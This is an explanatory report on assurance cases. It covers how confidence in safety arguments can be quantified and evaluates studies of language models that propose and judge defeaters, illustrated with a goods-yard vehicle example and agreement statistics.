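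The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that safety cases are bad for people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. This is good practice, but Greenblatt's criticism still applies to a developer who writes the case at the end of development.

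Barrett and colleagues propose that decision-makers write a "Personal Understanding Statement", a small assurance case for the claim that they understand enough to make the decision. For each of the four things, they would have to show that they can explain it, reason about it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. They would also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters. A manager approving the goods-yard vehicle might have to predict what would happen if fog blinded both the camera and the laser scanner, and explain why the detector's test score is not enough to predict this.

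Decision-makers would also need to know where the argument simplifies reality and whether each simplification is accurate enough for their decision. For example, DeepMind assumes that a model either has an ability or lacks it. This assumption may do little harm if a model fails every task badly, but it matters more if the model succeeds on some.

Barrett and colleagues tried their method on a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its robots. They devised tests of the decision-maker's understanding but have not yet given them to anyone, so it is unknown whether the tests could distinguish a manager who understands the system from one who has memorised good answers. They also found that companies buying AI models cannot use the developer's safety case for the model as part of their own, because developers do not currently supply one.

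## Whether confidence can be calculated

DeepMind's reviewers rated its evidence in words such as "moderately" and "weakly", which readers can easily understand differently. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, recall that before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, people disagreed about what a "fair chance" of success meant. Stating a number would at least have exposed the disagreement. But numbers can also mislead. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, engineers worried that its seals would fail in the cold, while managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the uncertainty.

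### What the number would be for

A confidence figure is a subjective probability: how likely an assessor thinks a claim is to be true. It is separate from any number in the claim itself. The goods-yard team claims that the detector finds 99 in 100 pedestrians, and an assessor might be 90 per cent confident in that claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* compares this to a weather forecaster who predicts sunshine and has been right 19 times out of 20.

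With numerical estimates of confidence, a team could compare two versions of an argument, or find the part that most reduces confidence in the whole and work on that next. It could also match its effort to the risk, as standards such as DO-178C already do by requiring less rigour for software that can do less harm. For a less critical system, *Assurance 2.0* advises keeping all the claims and accepting somewhat weaker support for them, because removing claims would leave gaps in the reasoning. Numerical estimates can help the team do this consistently.

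### The sum of doubts

Doubt is 1 minus confidence, so an assessor who is 99 per cent confident in a claim has 1 per cent doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby give a simple rule for passing doubt up a deductive step:

doubt in a claim ≤ sum of the doubts in everything that supports it

The claim can be false only if at least one of its supports, including the sideclaim, is false. The chance of that is no more than the sum of their separate chances of being false. If two supports could be false together, the sum counts that possibility twice, which makes the result more cautious. The rule therefore holds whether or not the supports are independent.

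If an assessor has 99 per cent confidence in each of five supports, the doubts add up to 5 per cent, so confidence in the claim is at least 95 per cent. If the supports are independent, the assessor can instead multiply the confidences, which gives 0.99^5, or 95.1 per cent. The gap between the two results grows with the number of supports.

| Supports, each at 99% | Guaranteed minimum | If independent | If they can only fail together |
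|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 95.1% | 99% |
| 20 | 80% | 82% | 99% |
| 100 | 0% | 37% | 99% |

The zero means that the rule doesn't guarantee any confidence in the claim. The claim may still be true, but the worst case is possible. Suppose a team knows that exactly one of its 100 test reports contains an error, but not which one. Each report is 99 per cent likely to be correct, yet the claim that they are all correct is certainly false.

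With either calculation, confidence in the top claim depends only on the evidence and assumptions at the bottom, not on the shape of the argument above them. A longer argument with more evidence therefore tends to score worse. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applied both calculations to a fragment of a case about AI and cyberattacks. The fragment had only seven parts, but each needed 99.3 per cent confidence for the whole to reach 95 per cent. The paper expresses doubt that anyone could be so sure about uncertain future events.

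In another example from that work, a developer claims that it would withdraw a dangerous AI function within a week. It would have to detect the attack, revise the safety case and take the system offline. The estimated confidences in these steps are 48, 81 and 56 per cent. The doubts add up to 115 per cent, so the sum of doubts guarantees no minimum confidence in the claim. Multiplying the confidences gives 22 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that multiplying is exactly right here, even though the steps depend on each other, because each estimate already assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. They no longer recommend either calculation for general use.

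### Bayesian networks and belief functions

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows show how claims depend on each other, with a table of probabilities for each claim. For example, whether a program passes its tests depends on whether the program is correct and whether the test oracle, which decides if each output is right, is correct. Engineers derive both from the same specification, so one mistake there could make the program wrong and make the oracle accept it. A network can include this connection, and software can then calculate how much a passed test should raise confidence in the program. But someone has to draw the arrows and fill in the tables, and an assurance argument does not contain all the information they need.

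Belief functions, from a generalisation of probability called Dempster–Shafer theory, separate disbelief from ignorance. In one version, an assessor divides a total of 1 between belief, disbelief and uncertainty. If nobody has tested the goods-yard detector at night, the assessor can put everything into uncertainty. If good tests support both sides, the assessor might put half into belief and half into disbelief. A single probability of 50 per cent could describe either situation, although only the first calls for a night test. Techniques differ in the rules they use to combine these opinions as they pass up the argument.

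### What happened when NASA researchers changed the examples

Of the twelve techniques that Graydon and Holloway examined at NASA, five used Bayesian networks, six used belief functions or related methods, and one used weighted averages. Most of the papers presented a worked example with a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the examples where they could, then altered them while keeping each technique's original rules and weights as far as possible, so that nobody could blame odd results on misuse.

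A technique by Ayoub and colleagues rates how sufficient the support for a claim is. Graydon and Holloway extended its example from two hazards to 21. With good evidence throughout, the top claim scored 0.80. When they made the evidence for one hazard almost worthless, the score fell only to 0.77, which was still acceptable under the technique. When they then redescribed 19 of the well-controlled hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence, the score fell to 0.08.

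Another technique gave 89 per cent confidence that a system was safe when there was 85 per cent confidence that the list of hazards was complete. With only 0.1 per cent confidence that the list was complete, it still gave 86 per cent confidence that the system was safe.

A third technique scored a hazard log partly on whether someone other than its author had checked it and whether there was information about the team's competence. Because the technique scored only whether that information existed, a log written and checked by two engineers with a long record of incompetence could get top marks.

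Graydon and Holloway found implausible results for nine of the twelve techniques. Two of the other three had no worked example to reproduce, and the example for the third was not suited to fair alteration. Bloomfield and Rushby later overstated the finding when they wrote that Graydon and Holloway's review had shown implausible results for all twelve.

Only two of the techniques came with any empirical assessment. For one, 31 master's students judged example arguments. When a student judged the same argument twice, the two answers typically differed by between 0.6 and 1 step on a five-point scale, and the technique's results differed from the students' answers by about as much. This is encouraging, but the researchers had used the same answers to set up the technique. For the other, 13 of 21 safety experts who had seen a presentation agreed that the technique would make assessments more accurate,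 but they could not have known this because nobody had measured its accuracy.

Graydon and Holloway accept that a few odd results do not show how often a technique goes wrong, and that an imperfect technique could still do better than unaided judgement. But they say that only controlled experiments or historical studies could show that it does. They suggest testing whether different people get similar results from the same argument, whether different acceptable arguments for one system get similar scores, and whether systems with high scores have fewer accidents.

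### Replies to the review

Hafver and colleagues list *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases* (Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina, 2021) among later methods that try to answer the criticism, but they themselves prefer to call a claim true, false or uncertain.

Bloomfield and Rushby now choose how to calculate confidence in a claim according to why it has several supports. The table shows six of their rules applied to the same three supports, with confidences of 90, 85 and 80 per cent.

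| How the supports are related | Calculation | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| All are needed, and nobody knows how they are related | Add the doubts | 55% |
| All are needed, and they are independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
| Each builds on the ones before | Multiply the confidences, with the last two raised to 89% and 95% because the earlier supports hold | 76% |
| Each covers a separate, equal part of the risk | Take the average | 85% |
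| They remove the same doubts | Take the highest | 90% |
| They remove doubts independently | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

The result ranges from 55 to 99.7 per cent depending on how the supports are related, so a person's judgement about that relationship can affect the result more than the confidence estimates do.

Bloomfield and Rushby say that their method avoids the problems Graydon and Holloway found. It handles redescribed hazards if people weight each hazard by its share of the risk, because 19 hazards merged into one then keep their combined weight. But the average can still hide bad evidence. If 20 of 21 equally weighted hazards have 80 per cent confidence and the other has 5 per cent, the average is 76 per cent. The method guards against this only because people must judge the argument sound before anyone calculates confidence, and they should reject a case with worthless evidence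 for a hazard.

The method can also give odd results. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, testing gives 95 per cent confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and an automated analysis gives 90 per cent. Multiplying the doubts, 5 and 10 per cent, leaves 0.5 per cent doubt, or 99.5 per cent confidence. They then multiply this by 90 per cent confidence in the sideclaim that the two methods are different enough, and get just under 90 per cent. This is less than the 95 per cent from testing alone, although adding a second method that overlaps with the first does not make the tests worse.

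In *Certus*, Diemert and Weber (2025) propose a language in which people use words to describe how strongly they believe a claim, each word standing for a range of values without sharp boundaries. Users can tell the software, for example, to give a claim the lowest belief among its supports, or roughly the average. This avoids false precision, but someone still has to choose which rule to use.

Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, found that the extra work was a key barrier to using quantitative confidence methods. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, estimate how much work three of these methods would need for a case with about 350 boxes, if software supplied sensible defaults.

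| Method | Human decisions | Estimated hours |
|---|---|---|
| Certus | 390 | 13 |
| Bayesian network | 480 | 14 |
| Belief functions | 735 | 26 |

Diemert and Weber estimated the assessment times rather than measuring them. They assumed five minutes for each decision about evidence and 30 seconds for each decision about a reasoning step, and they call the results rough illustrations. Belief functions look slow mainly because assessors must answer two questions about each piece of evidence, at five minutes each. The number of decisions is more informative than the hours because it shows how much people still have to decide even with the software's help.

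None of these newer proposals includes the kind of experiment Graydon and Holloway asked for. Diemert and Weber estimate the resources needed to produce a confidence value, but they don't assess whether the value is right.

### Why soundness comes first

Bloomfield and Rushby think many earlier techniques went wrong because they used one number both to decide whether an argument is sound and to measure how strongly to believe it. A missing hazard is a flaw in the argument, and good evidence about other hazards should not compensate for it. In Assurance 2.0, people therefore judge soundness first, and repair an unsound argument instead of giving it a low score.

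Calculated confidence helps a team see where to work next, even if the figures are only roughly right. Clarissa can colour claims red, amber or green according to their confidence. Suppose a claim has three supports with doubts of 1, 1 and 10 per cent. Removing one of the small doubts entirely would reduce the total from 12 to 11 per cent, while halving the large one would reduce it to 7. The figure for the top claim is less useful, because the calculations are so conservative that a good case can score very low.

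There is one calculation for which Bloomfield and Rushby do want a figure for the whole case. Let c be the confidence that an aircraft design has no faults that could cause a catastrophe, and p the chance that a design with such a fault fails on any one flight. The chance of n flights without a catastrophe is then:

c + (1 − c)(1 − p)^n

As the number of flights grows, the second part shrinks towards zero but c stays the same. If c is 90 per cent, the chance of no catastrophe in the whole life of the fleet is at least 90 per cent. Experience from earlier flights can then raise the estimate. The formula shows why good reasons from the design can make up for limited testing. But the method requires c to be above 90 per cent, and adding up doubts may never produce a figure that high. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore expect people to decide that the case is good enough through "a holistic human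 assessment".

### Where the numbers come from

Every calculation starts with someone's judgement of the evidence and assumptions. Hafver and colleagues point out that a number does not show how anyone arrived at it. An assessor who watched the goods yard for a month and one who guessed could both write "95 per cent", and the software would treat both figures the same.

Bloomfield and Rushby admit that they "plucked from the air" the probabilities in their illustrative Bayesian network. They think estimating such figures is still useful because it makes people consider how claims depend on each other. But a precise result can hide a mistake from a reader who doesn't check it against the inputs. In their table, an incorrect program passes its tests 5 per cent of the time with a correct oracle and 30 per cent with a bad one. They report that it passes 33.07 per cent of the time overall, which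 is impossible, because no average of 5 and 30 can be more than 30. Their published inputs give about 14 per cent.

Suppose an assessor of the goods-yard vehicle is 99 per cent confident in the test result, 99 per cent confident in the reasoning step, and 95 per cent confident that the test images resemble the yard. The doubts add up to 7 per cent, so confidence in the top claim is at least 93 per cent. A colleague who has seen workers crouch to strap down pallets might have only 20 per cent confidence in the assumption about the images, and would correctly calculate a minimum of 18 per cent. Even in the first assessor's figures, most of the doubt is about the images, which is a good reason to look at the yard before approving the vehicle.

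## Whether language models can find and judge defeaters

A calculation of confidence means little until someone has judged the evidence and assumptions behind it. Language models can read an argument in ordinary English and list objections in seconds, so researchers have asked whether these models could do some of this judging.

Proposing a defeater is a different task from judging one, which means deciding whether it is a sound reason for doubt and whether the team has answered it. Suppose a model is given the goods-yard argument and suggests that the detector may miss people who are crouching. It can suggest this without any information about the yard, but someone has to find out whether people there do crouch, and later check whether the team's new photographs and tests deal with the problem. A bad suggestion wastes a few minutes of a reviewer's time, but if a model wrongly marks the problem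 as solved, the vehicle could hit a crouching worker.

### Proposing defeaters

In an early experiment, *CoDefeater* (2024), researchers gave GPT-3.5 the claims from two assurance cases for which analysts had already listed 103 and 20 defeaters. The model missed fewer than 15 per cent of them and proposed five new ones. The researchers examined 17 missed defeaters and found that the model struggled with those that questioned an implicit assumption. In the goods-yard argument, for example, each test image shows one pedestrian, so the team implicitly assumes that the detector also works when one person is standing partly behind another.

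*Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, NASA, 2025) reviewed 14 works on language models and assurance cases. Six tested whether a model could reproduce something people had already written. Graydon and Lehman object that the examples came from papers older than the models' training cut-off, so a model might have been repeating its training data. The examples were also small and academic, and left out much of what real safety standards require. Matches can also be partial. In one of these tests, a model proposed defeaters for 58 statements about the Large Hadron Collider and completely identified only "more than half" of the defeaters people had written.

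GPT-3.5 is several generations old, but no published study seems to have repeated the CoDefeater test with a model from 2026. The evidence about newer models is less direct.

In 2025 Bloomfield asked ChatGPT and Gemini Pro to find defeaters in the report of an engineering project called Hardens. Both listed the main risks, such as faulty tools, incomplete requirements and human error. ChatGPT wrote that an over-simplified model of a system can hide real defects. Gemini was more specific, naming the model and suggesting that it left out timing and hardware failures. They identified the general class of the defeater that Bloomfield considered most important, but not the defeater itself.

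More recently, *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tested models on logic puzzles that asked whether a conclusion followed from a list of facts and rules. In some puzzles, a fact that the conclusion needed was missing. GPT-5.5 correctly answered that the conclusion did not follow in 84 of these, but it named the missing fact in only 34. In 21 it blamed other facts, though the rules could prove them, in 15 its explanation was vague or incomplete, and in 14 it gave no explanation. These counts are approximate because a language model marked the explanations.

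A missing fact in a puzzle is like an unstated assumption in a safety case, because in both the conclusion depends on something left out. Newer models therefore probably still have the weakness in CoDefeater to some degree, often noticing that an argument has a gap but misidentifying it. A team that acted on the wrong explanation would repair the wrong part of its case. The comparison is imperfect because spotting an assumption about a goods yard depends less on a long chain of deductions than on general knowledge, which language models have plenty of.

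### Hazards and flaws in reasoning

Graydon and Lehman also question whether everything the models find is a defeater. Some published defeaters, such as a power failure, are ways for the system to fail rather than flaws in an argument. The two are easy to confuse. *Defeater Cards* distinguishes defeaters from the events in a fault tree, but its opening example uses the possibility of wind shear higher up to challenge the claim that a drone can fly safely in the current wind. A hazard analysis of a drone should already include wind shear.

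A model could suggest, without reading the safety case, that the vehicle in the goods yard may not stop in time on ice, because that hazard applies to almost any vehicle. It would have to compare the claim with the evidence to notice a flaw in the reasoning, such as the team's claim that the brakes work all year when it tested them only in July.

The distinction is not sharp, because a missing hazard is also a flaw in any argument that claims to cover all the hazards. Still, it affects how to read these experiments. A model could score well mostly by listing common hazards, which engineers already have methods for finding. Graydon and Lehman ask whether a search for defeaters is meant to add to those methods or replace them, and whether it is worth the cost. Researchers could start to answer this by reporting how many of a model's defeaters were already in the project's hazard log.

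### How far two experts agreed

Viger, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, used a language model to generate 171 defeaters for two industrial assurance cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the CERN system. The developers of the cases confirmed 25 per cent of the defeaters as reasonable doubts or errors in the argument.

Two reviewers also rated three parts of each defeater: what the flaw was, where it was in the argument, and why it mattered. A part scored 0 if it was absent or unusable, 1 if generic, and 2 if specific and reasonable. One defeater for the cruise control was that nobody could be sure a "black box" radar and machine-learning system would keep a safe distance. It scored 1 for "what" because the doubt was vague, 0 for "where" because it did not refer to a particular claim, and 2 for "why" because it explained that people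 cannot predict the failures of a system they do not understand.

Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, later measured how far the reviewers agreed. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the proportion of items that two people rate the same. Expected agreement is the proportion they would rate the same by chance if each assigned ratings at random but kept their own proportions of each rating. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less than expected by chance.

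For the "why" part of the 75 cruise-control defeaters, the ratings were as follows.

| Rating | First reviewer | Second reviewer | Chance that both give it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.0002 |
| 1 | 19 | 24 | 0.081 |
| 2 | 55 | 50 | 0.489 |

The last column adds up to an expected agreement of 0.57. The reviewers gave the same rating to 42 of the 75 defeaters, so their observed agreement was 0.56. This gives:

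κ = (0.56 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57) ≈ −0.02

They agreed on the other parts somewhat more.

| Part of the defeater | Cruise control | CERN |
|---|---|---|
| What | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Where | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Why | −0.02 | 0.15 |

Kappa also depends on how evenly people use the ratings. When most items get the same rating, kappa can be low even though people usually agree. Suppose two reviewers sort 100 defeaters into good and bad, and agree on 82. If each calls half of the defeaters good, expected agreement is 50 per cent and kappa is 0.64. If each calls 90 of the 100 good, expected agreement is (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1), or 82 per cent, and kappa is zero.

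This explains part of the result for the cruise control, where 70 per cent of the "why" ratings were 2. If both reviewers had used the three ratings equally often, the same 42 agreements would have given a kappa of 0.34. But the reviewers disagreed about 33 of the 75 defeaters, which is a lot on a three-point scale. It is hard to test a machine's judgement against experts who disagree this often.

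### A classifier trained on agreement

Rohlinger and colleagues tried to make the ratings more consistent by training a classifier to assign one of the three scores. They trained it mainly on defeaters that both reviewers had rated the same for "what" and "why". They then tested it on 92 others where the reviewers had disagreed, and reported that kappa improved by about 40 per cent.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers chose the test defeaters for the reviewers' disagreement about them, so the reviewers' agreement with each other was bound to be poor. For the "why" part of the cruise-control defeaters, their kappa was −0.50. The classifier did better, with −0.09 against one reviewer and 0.10 against the other, but it had given 40 of the 42 defeaters a score of 2. A program that gave every defeater a 2 without reading it would have shown much the same improvement.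 Its kappa with each reviewer would be zero, because its observed and expected agreement would be equal. Across its ratings of "what" and "why" in both cases, the classifier was clearly better than such a program only on "what" for the cruise control, where its kappa was 0.34 with each reviewer.

Even a classifier that perfectly reproduced the experts' agreed ratings would reproduce their shared mistakes. Both experts might call a doubt about the radar specific and reasonable without knowing that the carmaker had replaced the radar a year earlier. The classifier would also give it a 2, because it uses only the defeater's wording and its place in the argument. To learn whether defeaters are correct, it would need examples that someone had investigated, with the findings recorded.

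### Language models as reviewers

Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, asked four models to review four assurance cases, including cases for part of a driverless car, a hospital infusion pump and a messaging server. The models applied four criteria from the GSN standard, ranging from whether a reader can follow the argument to whether anything defeats it. With three styles of instruction and five repetitions, they produced 960 reviews. One assessor rated every review from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) for informativeness (how concretely it explains itself), coherence (how free it is of invented or nonsensical statements) and usefulness (how much it would help the argument's developer).

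The table shows the average ratings for the criterion about defeaters, when the models had step-by-step instructions and an example of a finished review.

| Model | Informativeness | Coherence | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4o | 1.3 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 |

The reviews were detailed but only moderately useful, perhaps because the models produced general objections that they could not check. For example, one of DeepSeek-R1's defeaters was that the driverless car's operational test logs might not support the two claims that relied on them if the logs did not cover both design and operation comprehensively. A similar objection could apply to any evidence in any safety case. A person could check this one by opening the logs, but the models had only the text of the argument. Without the supporting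 documents, they also produced objections to sound documents.

The models also made simpler mistakes. The infusion pump case contains two different claims labelled G3, and Gemini reported that both lacked support, although one had evidence below it. All four models sometimes missed claims left without any support, which ordinary software can find by following the links in the diagram.

The models also scored the cases. Their average scores were similar, but their agreement on individual cases was about what chance would predict. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. Yu and colleagues conclude that people still need to refine the models' reviews. One expert judged the quality of the reviews, but there was no reference list of the faults in each case, so the study could not measure how many of the faults the models found. All four models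 now have successors, which may well do better.

Researchers can measure correctness directly by using puzzles whose answers a program can work out. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,440 problems about small symbolic arguments with rebutting, undermining and undercutting attacks. The best of the 18 models tested, Gemini 3.8 Flash, completely solved 82.4 per cent of the problems. When it had to find where the support for a failed claim broke down and which defeaters were responsible, it was completely right only 57.5 per cent of the time, although it scored 93.6 out of 100 with credit for partly correct answers.

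For a safety case, the lower figure matters more, because missing a single unresolved defeater can lead a reviewer to approve an unsound argument. Deveci and colleagues did not test Claude or OpenAI's proprietary GPT models, so other current models may do better. But their puzzles leave out the hardest part of reviewing a real case, which is deciding whether the facts are true. The puzzles supply every fact, so a program can work out the answer exactly.

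Deveci and colleagues also found that training can improve a model's ability to attack an argument much more than its ability to analyse one. After they trained a small model on puzzles of this kind, its success at constructing attacks, defences and other changes to an argument rose from 24 to 80 per cent, while its success at analysis rose only from 16 to 27 per cent. Developers should therefore not assume that a model that writes good defeaters can also judge them.

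### Models as assistants

People who favour using these models generally don't propose to let them make the decision. The talk *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) presents generated defeaters as questions for engineers to review. If a model invents a problem, the resulting false doubt at worst makes the engineers too cautious. Only about 5 per cent of the 171 generated defeaters were irrelevant or incoherent beyond repair.

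Viger also reports a study in which eight practitioners used the method while developing assurance cases. They added about 32 per cent of the generated defeaters to their cases. About 23 per cent of defeaters came only from the practitioners and about 30 per cent only from the model. The practitioners thought the model was especially useful as a check after their own first pass.

This is a good argument for letting models propose defeaters. Reading three suggestions to find a useful one is worth the effort if it identifies a real fault. The argument does not support letting models judge defeaters, because a model that wrongly accepts an answer to a defeater creates the false confidence that Viger wants to avoid. Proposing defeaters can also create false confidence if a team answers a hundred easy suggestions and concludes that its search was thorough. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in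 Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) likewise calls the model-based methods promising but limited in coverage and reliant on human judgement.

Graydon and Lehman doubt that human oversight will be enough, because supervising a model is a different task from thinking of objections, and nobody knows how well people supervise. They worry that a model could make the necessary thinking harder and tempt people to take short cuts. Bloomfield found that dialogue with ChatGPT and Gemini helped with understanding and gave a useful second opinion, but that searching for defeaters this way was "somewhat addictive" and could displace actual thinking.

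The practitioners' preference for using the model after a first pass suggests a partial remedy. Reviewers who write down their own doubts first have at least done some thinking before they see the model's output. Graydon and Lehman also suggest that if a model has merely absorbed common patterns of objection, engineers could get the same help more cheaply from a checklist. Researchers could test this by giving one group of engineers a model and another a checklist, allowing both the same time, and comparing how many real faults they find. Nobody seems to have done this yet.

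### When the reviewer has the same blind spots

A reviewer is less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the system under review. Suppose the goods-yard company replaces its detector with a large model trained on photographs and captions from the web, then uses a language model trained on much of the same web data to review the safety case. If workers crouching beside pallets are rare in that data, the detector may miss them and the language model may fail to raise the problem.

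A reviewing model's approval can be much weaker evidence if the model shares the detector's blind spot. Suppose the model raises no serious objection to 90 per cent of good cases and 20 per cent of cases with a fault of this kind. By the comparison behind Good's measure, its approval then multiplies the odds that there is no such fault by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. If it shares the detector's blind spot, however, it might also pass 90 per cent of the faulty cases. The ratio would then be 1, and its approval would be no evidence that the fault is absent.

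Shared blind spots can also mislead a team about how many defeaters it has yet to find. Bloomfield tried estimating this with a method that ecologists use to count fish. They catch some fish, tag them and put them back, then make a second catch and see how many have tags. In Bloomfield's version, each model's list of defeaters is a catch:

estimated total = (number on first list × number on second list) / number on both lists

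Bloomfield estimated about 70 defeaters from the full lists, but called the figure "not meaningful" and only a hint of a possible approach. One reason for caution is that models with similar training data do not produce independent lists.

Suppose a case has 70 defeaters, including 20 that neither model can recognise. If each model lists 40 of the other 50 at random, about 32 will be on both lists. The estimated total is then (40 × 40) / 32, or 50. The two lists together contain about 48 defeaters, so the team would think it had found nearly all of them when it had missed about 22.

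Using models from different companies may help, but only if they miss different problems. The models in Yu and colleagues' study came from three companies and scored the cases very inconsistently, yet every model missed some of the unsupported claims. Disagreement between models therefore does not show that one will catch what another misses.

Having a model check its own work is riskier still. Bloomfield used Gemini Pro to translate 285 claims from real safety cases into a logical form that software can process. The model changed or lost the meaning of 36 (about 13 per cent). Having it translate the logic back into English exposed many of these errors, but this check can fail. One claim was just the phrase "Threat assessment by system architecture". If the model had wrongly turned this into a statement that the assessment is adequate, its translation back into English would also have included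 "adequate", and the two versions would have matched.

A team can test whether a reviewing model shares blind spots with the system under review by planting faults in a safety case, including some that involve situations the system is known to handle badly. If the reviewer finds most of the other faults but few of these, the team should give its approval little weight where the system is weakest. This test covers only known weaknesses. *Defeater Cards* recommends recording which people or automated tools contributed to each defeater, so a later assessor could at least see whether every doubt about a learned system came from a similar model. If so, the assessor would have good reason to ask the people who work in the yard.
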